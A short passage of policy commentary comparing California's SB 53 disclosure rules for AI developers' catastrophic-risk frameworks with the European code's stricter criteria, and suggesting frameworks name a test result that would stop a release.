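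How far a company can retreat from its published commitments depends on what the law requires it to write. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, so an answer with little detail may be enough. The European code leaves less room for such an answer because it sets criteria that a framework must meet. California could copy that approach by requiring each framework to specify a test result that would stop a release.
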